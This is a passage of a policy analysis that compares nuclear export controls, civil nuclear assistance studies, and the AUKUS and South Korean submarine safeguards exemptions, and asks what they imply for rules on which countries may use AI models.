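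Clusters did not fully replace high-performance computers for India or anyone else. Los Alamos officials told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because operators had to do by hand much of what a supplier's software would do. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine, though the State Department thought clusters had made control ineffective. GAO said in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had had difficulty building. If that is right, the controls were still limiting their access to such machines, even if nobody knew how much the machines would help a weapons designer.

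Denying states nuclear facilities and material has a stronger record, though it can also push a program toward another route. France withdrew from building a reprocessing plant in Pakistan in 1978 under American pressure. This slowed Pakistan's plutonium work, but Khan was already building centrifuges, and Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium.

### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

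Individual cases can't show whether help makes proliferation more likely in general, so political scientists have compared recipients with other countries. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb than countries that didn't, especially if they also faced security threats. The relationship held even for help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

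Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied a much narrower kind of help: weapon designs, large quantities of weapons-usable material, and assistance in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Recipients of this "sensitive" assistance were also more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, which is less surprising because it directly removes the largest technical obstacles. His cases include France's help to Israel and China's to Pakistan.

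Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree mainly about whether ordinary civil help matters on its own. Kroenig was one of four critics who replied to Fuhrmann in a correspondence published in 2010, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. A state that wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil reactors and training first, so the desire for weapons could explain the agreements, or the agreements could explain the desire. Suppliers have also tended to help allies, the enemies of their enemies and, when they are democracies themselves, other democracies. A threatened ally is therefore likely to receive help and also has a motive to build a bomb.

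In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a different supplier, the IAEA's technical cooperation program, which helps members with medicine, farming and other civil uses of nuclear science as well as with reactors and fuel. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This suggests the content of the help matters, which supports filtering particular subjects more than banning particular countries.

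Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. Miller accepts that these programs increase a state's technical capacity, but argues that they also make a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly, because the state depends on foreign fuel and parts.

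All these studies cover few successes. Levite and Dalton count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s, most of which stopped or reversed course. Only ten states have ever built a nuclear weapon, so recoding one or two countries, or changing a program's start year, can noticeably alter a result.

Even if civil help makes a secret weapons program more likely, the effect could be small in practice. At Allison and Herzog's rate of 0.5% a year, an advanced state has about a 10% chance of starting a secret program within twenty years. If civil help doubled the yearly rate, that chance would rise to about 18%. The increase would worry a government, since even one new nuclear-armed state is a serious matter, but more than four in five recipients would still not start a program. The evidence is enough to justify conditions on sensitive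 help, but it is weak support for refusing a country ordinary technical training or AI subscriptions because it might one day want a bomb.

### Reactors, computers and models

Fuhrmann's finding about training is the closest match to AI, since a model also passes on knowledge, but the comparison is loose. An engineer trained abroad brings home practical skill and can train others, while someone who learns reactor physics from a model may still be unable to run a reactor. Civil agreements also often came with equipment and fuel, which a model doesn't supply. Developers therefore can't use these studies to estimate how much risk an answer adds, though the studies suggest considering which part of the fuel cycle it concerns.

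A developer has more control over a hosted model, which runs on its own computers, than Canada had over CIRUS or Cray had over the machine in Tel Aviv. The developer can record what users ask, refuse particular subjects and close an account at once. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours in June 2026. A partner whose government changed, as Iran's did, would lose access to further help but keep the answers it already had.

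This control depends on where the model runs and who may see the questions. A laboratory with classified work will want a copy on an isolated network, as Los Alamos has, and the developer then sees only what the customer's rules allow. India's cyber agency already limits its experiments with Mythos for similar secrecy reasons. Even a developer that could read every question about air flow over a nose cone might not know what the nose cone was for, which is the problem officials had with Israeli aircraft designs.

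A supplier that can withdraw a model easily may do so more often. India waited two years for the Bangalore Cray before it gave up, but the June order left Indian companies no time. If they follow the advice to run some models on their own machines, they will do roughly what India did with PARAM, except that they don't have to build a substitute.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control their use. Anyone with suitable chips can run the model offline, remove its refusals with further training and pass on a copy that works as well as the original. Canada could stop supplying India's reactors with parts and fuel after 1974. Published weights need no such supplies, so in this respect they are more like Khan's centrifuge drawings than the CIRUS reactor. They are also easier to use than the drawings, which were of little value without precision workshops and special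 steel.

Governments can still restrict the chips, and the computer tiers are a fairly close precedent. The 1990s limits failed partly because they applied to each machine, and buyers could link several. The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids this by counting the total computing power a customer gets, though a customer might still divide its orders among several companies. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a limit that stops Pakistan from training a leading model might not stop a Pakistani laboratory from running one that somebody else has published.

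## What AUKUS and the submarine agreements change

Australia has no nuclear weapons, no power reactors and no plant that enriches uranium, yet it expects to operate submarines that run on weapon-grade uranium. It will get them through AUKUS, a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. South Korea, which is much closer to being able to build a bomb, won American approval for its own nuclear-powered submarines in November 2025. Both countries plan to take nuclear material out of normal inspection for military use, which safeguards rules allow. This may make them harder cases for an AI access rule than they look as US treaty allies and NPT members with good recent inspection records.

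### The two strands of AUKUS

The submarine strand begins with training. From 2027, up to four American submarines and one British submarine will rotate through HMAS Stirling, a naval base in Western Australia. Australia will then buy Virginia-class submarines from the United States in the early 2030s and build a new class, with the first boat due in the early 2040s. Australia's submarines will carry only conventional weapons.

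The US Navy has chosen the USS Colorado as the first submarine to join Submarine Rotational Force-West (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The submarine arrived on 27 October for a month of maintenance and should return at the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Rear Adm. Cavano*.

It is less certain that Australia will get the submarines it wants to buy. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, said in October that deliveries would start from around 2030 (The Straits Times' *AUKUS on track for Australia nuclear-powered subs in early 2030s*). American yards were completing about 1.1 Virginia-class submarines a year in the September quarter, according to HeadTopics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*, and the US government once said it needed 2.3 a year to meet its commitment. The US Navy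 expects to reach two a year in 2032, when it is supposed to transfer the first boat. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the sale would leave the American fleet smaller for many years. Marles replied that production is improving, and the yards have added workers, but the completion rate has not risen yet. Australia will have no naval fuel before the 2030s, so any classification of it now would be based on a plan.

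Under the other strand of AUKUS, the three countries share advanced military technology, including artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, quantum sensors and hypersonic missiles. In 2026 they tested more than 40 technologies off the Californian coast in an exercise called Maritime Big Play.

### How uranium can leave inspection

The standard safeguards agreement covers nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities" (text published online by the Federation of American Scientists). A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, so the agreement needed a separate rule for it, which is paragraph 14. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf 2025) traces this rule mainly to Italy and West Germany, which intervened in the NPT negotiations of 1967–68 and then helped to put the paragraph into the standard agreement.

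Paragraph 14 is the naval propulsion exemption, though it covers any non-explosive military use of nuclear material. A state that wants to use it must first tell the IAEA what it plans. The state must also make clear that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.

The state and the IAEA then negotiate an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when safeguards stop and resume. Safeguards stop only while the material is in the military activity, and they apply again as soon as it returns to a peaceful one. In the meantime, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material and of any exports. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It cannot approve or reject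 the submarine program and has no right to classified details.

The NPT never mentions submarines. IAEA (2022) describes the permission to use nuclear material in them as an inference from Articles II and III, and adds that it does not cover material supplied only for peaceful purposes. Uranium that a country buys under an ordinary civil nuclear agreement therefore can't go into a submarine. This is why Australia has a separate military agreement with Washington and London, and why South Korea needs one.

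No state has used the exemption, mainly because the states that operate nuclear-powered submarines don't have comprehensive safeguards and so don't need it. The National Interest's *Bad Precedent* lists these states as the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India. Canada planned to buy nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but cancelled two years later, before it had any fuel to exempt. Brazil has worked on a nuclear-powered submarine for decades and began talks with the IAEA in December 2021 about its own version of the rule. The submarine's fuel, reportedly enriched to less than 20%, will come from Brazilian plants.

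### The arrangement with Australia

In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA for talks on an arrangement covering the submarines' nuclear fuel. That May, IAEA staff visited the naval base and the site where Australia plans to build submarines. They have since collected environmental samples, and they monitor the relevant sites by satellite. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the talks cover what Australia must report, what inspectors may verify before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts and when normal safeguards resume. The three partners have agreed that no nuclear material will move to Australia until the arrangement is in place. It was still unfinished in September 2026.

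The submarines' reactors should run for about 33 years without refuelling. Rauf, a former IAEA official, thinks inspectors could measure the fuel before it leaves the United States or Britain, put seals on the reactor unit, check during port visits that nobody has opened it, and verify the spent fuel at the end of the reactor's life. They could not do these checks at sea, and would have to re-establish what they knew when the reactor came ashore. He objects that the IAEA has not published even a general account of how such checks would work.

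Sébastien Philippe, then a researcher at Princeton, estimated in 2021 that six to twelve submarines would need three to six tonnes of highly enriched uranium over about thirty years. At the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg per weapon, three tonnes would be enough for more than 100 weapons. Rauf's figure of tens of tonnes looks too high for the eight or so boats that Australia plans.

### The argument over precedent

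James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2021 that AUKUS would seriously harm non-proliferation, although he was not really concerned that Australia would misuse the fuel. He feared that another government would later use a naval reactor program as cover for weapons work and cite Australia when others objected. Grossi acknowledged within weeks of the announcement that AUKUS could set a precedent, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021).

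Iran is an obvious candidate to claim the exemption. In 2018 it told the IAEA that it had decided to develop naval nuclear propulsion, and Iranian officials have mentioned submarines as a reason to enrich uranium far beyond what power stations need. If Iran claimed the exemption for some of its 60% enriched uranium, it would rely on the same paragraph as Australia. The IAEA could hardly agree terms now for uranium it cannot find, but that obstacle would disappear if inspections resumed.

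Australia's defenders point out that it has told the IAEA it will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines and has no plans to make fuel. The reactors will arrive as complete, welded units, and removing the uranium would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine. Turning that uranium into weapons material would require chemical plants that Australia does not have and says it will not seek. Australia considered building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s but has no weapons program now, and every year since 2000 the IAEA has concluded that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. In the UK government's *AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025), Britain and the United States also promised not to assist, encourage or induce Australia to acquire nuclear weapons, in language close to Article I.

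GCSP (2024), a Geneva institute for security policy, rejects the word "loophole". It argues that the safeguards system permits naval propulsion but has hardly regulated it, and that Australia's case is a chance to write better rules. This is a reasonable legal reading, since Paragraph 14 dates from the early 1970s and Iran could have invoked it even if AUKUS had never existed.

It is more doubtful that Australia's terms will restrain other countries. In 2023 the partners said they wanted to set "the strongest precedent", and if every later applicant had to accept sealed foreign reactors and give up enrichment, Iran could not qualify. But the partners told the IAEA board in November 2025 that a single model for all countries would not be effective (Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*), and Grossi has said that the arrangement will not be a template.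 If the strict terms bind only Australia, another government can cite Australia's use of the exemption and ignore the conditions. The critics have the better argument on this point, though they have not shown that a government determined to build a bomb would have waited for an example.

### China's objections

China has repeatedly placed AUKUS on the IAEA board's agenda and questioned whether the transfer of submarine fuel complies with the NPT. The partners' latest reply, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), argues that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level as long as they are not for weapons and respect safeguards. It also says that the IAEA has authority to negotiate with each state in confidence, that the finished arrangement will go to the board, and that China is using the agenda for political purposes.

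On 18 November 2026 China extended its objection to cover South Korea's submarine project. China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the IAEA board and all member states should decide how to monitor the submarines' fuel, and called the project the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. The US State Department replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*).

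China has a clear military interest in opposing submarines that would operate near its navy, but the procedural complaint has some merit. Rauf also wants the members to discuss the general principles openly, and he notes that nobody has defined the "appropriate action" the board should take on a finished arrangement. The partners say that letting other governments interfere in one state's safeguards talks would make every state's talks political. A board discussion of principles, with the classified details left to inspectors, would partly meet both concerns.

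Other governments have mostly supported the process. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) and Japan's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025) both welcomed the information Australia had provided. Rauf names Japan as a possible future applicant, so its support may be partly self-interested.

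### South Korea's submarines and fuel

President Trump and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, agreed on nuclear-powered submarines for South Korea at a summit in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet in November, the United States approved the project and promised to cooperate on it, "including avenues to source fuel". It also supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing of spent fuel in South Korea. The existing civil nuclear agreement requires American consent for both, and Seoul wants that requirement loosened.

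Little has followed on the American side. Officials met in Seoul in June 2026 to discuss submarines, enrichment and reprocessing, but a second round planned for July in Washington has not taken place (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*). In October an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but that "a lot of issues" remained (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). The Korea Times opinion article *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026) argues that the two governments still need to settle who supplies the fuel, who owns it, when it arrives and what happens to the spent fuel.

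Seoul has gone ahead anyway. On 6 November its arms procurement agency approved an acquisition strategy for the program, Jang Bogo N. The program should begin in 2027, with the first submarine launched in the mid-2030s and deployed in the late 2030s. In May the planning minister put the cost at about 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion). Officials want a military nuclear agreement under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act and cite AUKUS as the model, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). AUKUS is therefore already a precedent for an American ally. Any agreement is likely to face close scrutiny in Congress, where the Democrats won both chambers in November. The party has not taken a position against the project, but Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, expects its non-proliferation advocates to seek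 more conditions.

South Korea's talks with the IAEA are moving faster. In September, South Korea formally notified the IAEA that it wanted an arrangement under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026), and it held a first technical consultation on 8 October. In its first report on the project, the IAEA said it was satisfied with Seoul's engagement. A South Korean official said Washington would not hand over nuclear material if these talks went badly (Korea JoongAng Daily, *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*).

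| | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Weapon-grade uranium | Uranium enriched to 20% or less |
| Maker of the reactor and fuel | The United States and Britain | South Korea, from imported uranium |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Will not pursue either for the submarines | Wants both for civil use; needs US consent |
| IAEA conclusion that all nuclear material is in peaceful use | Every year since 2000 | Every year since 2007 |
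| Talks on the exemption | Since 2023, unfinished | Since October 2026, continuing through 2027 |
| First submarine in service | Early 2030s, if the United States delivers | Late 2030s |

South Korea's fuel, at 20% enrichment, is further from weapon grade than Australia's, and nobody builds bombs from uranium at that level. But enriching natural uranium to 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade, so a state with a stock at 20% and its own enrichment plant could get there much faster than one starting from natural uranium. South Korea would also handle the uranium in its own factories, whereas Australia would receive it in welded reactor units. Inspectors would still cover the enrichment plant and the uranium until it entered the exemption, which would make diversion at those stages risky. A government that left the NPT would no longer face those inspections.

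The other difference is political. For several years polls have found around 70% of South Koreans in favour of having their own nuclear weapons, although support falls sharply when the question mentions sanctions or other costs. Lee's government says it will keep its NPT commitments. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned in June that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). The submarines might reduce the demand for a bomb by reassuring South Koreans about North Korea and the United States, or they might give a future government more of what it would need to build one, and both could happen at different times.

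### Whether AUKUS opens the door to AI models

The AI work that the AUKUS governments have described is military and specialised. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries retrained AI models while their drones were in flight and exchanged the models. They have also worked on shared algorithms that process sonar data from patrol aircraft. This sharing covers software that the three armed forces built or commissioned, and it gives Australia no claim on a commercial model such as Claude or GPT. In 2024 the United States dropped licence requirements for much of its defence and dual-use trade with Australia and Britain, which makes it easier for engineers from the three countries to work together.

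AUKUS did not protect Australian or British access to commercial models when that access came into dispute. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Australians and Britons along with all other foreign nationals. Washington's plan for "trusted partners" came up at the G7, to which Australia does not belong. Earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had put Australia in the same top tier for chips as Japan and South Korea, and all three were founders of Pax Silica. Australia therefore ranks with other close allies on chips and supply chains, and its submarine agreement has brought no additional access.

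The developers' published weapons thresholds name no countries, so they contain no exception for AUKUS. AUKUS governments may get special terms by contract, as Anthropic allows for selected government agencies, but such agreements are mostly private. If an Australian agency had one, outsiders might not know, and they would find it hard to tell whether AUKUS was the reason.

### Four classifications of two allies

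A single rule against helping any state weapons program would not flag Australia or South Korea, since neither has a known nuclear weapons program. A submarine with conventional torpedoes is a weapon, but its reactor is not a nuclear weapon, so a model that greatly helped a state design a compact reactor might cross no CBRN threshold. Filters, however, may treat questions about weapon-grade fuel, or about recovering uranium from spent fuel, the same way whether they come from a submarine engineer or a bomb designer, and an Australian would get the same refusal as an Iranian. This would matter little to Australia, because its partners supply the reactors, but it could be a nuisance to South Korea, which intends to design its own.

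A rule based on alliances would easily admit both Australia and South Korea. The South Korean and US governments describe South Korea's submarines as an important alliance capability, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability* (2026). But the United States shares warhead design information with Britain, gives Australia naval reactors and has so far only made South Korea a promise. An AI rule with one category for partners would hide these differences, and a developer would have no obvious way to choose which should count.

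The agreements also change how much each ally depends on Washington. South Korea still relies on American protection, as it did when it gave up its weapons program in the 1970s, but a domestic enrichment plant and its own naval reactors would reduce what Washington could withhold. Australia's submarines will make it more dependent, because it cannot make their fuel.

Treaty membership and inspections also favour both, but because of the exemption, anyone defending this approach must say exactly what the test is. Australia will fail a test that requires all nuclear material to be under inspection as soon as its first fuelled submarine goes to sea, but it will pass one that requires only compliance with its safeguards agreement, which allows the exemption. The IAEA's annual list would be an awkward guide, since its best finding is that all of a country's nuclear material "remained in peaceful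 activities", and fuel in a warship is not in a peaceful activity. India could ask why its uninspected naval fuel should count against it when Australia's does not. A fair answer is that Australia must tell the IAEA how much fuel it has and accept inspections of everything else, while India has promised neither. That is a real difference, but a smaller one than the difference between Japan and India today.

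The two countries differ most clearly when ranked by how much a model would add. A model could teach Australian engineers a great deal about weapons, but Australia has no usable fissile material, so it could not turn that knowledge into a weapon for years. Its submarine fuel changes this only slightly. A government willing to wreck its submarines and leave the NPT could extract the uranium, and advice on the chemistry would then be more useful than advice on warhead design.

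South Korea already has a large nuclear industry, submarine-launched missiles, and politicians who want a weapons option. Like Australia, it lacks fissile material, which puts it below Japan in 2026. If Washington agrees to enrichment or reprocessing, material will become less of an obstacle and warhead design more of one. An AI model's advice would then be worth more to South Korea, even if neither the model nor South Korea's intentions had changed. A developer that ranked states this way would have to revise its list after each fuel agreement as well as each new model.
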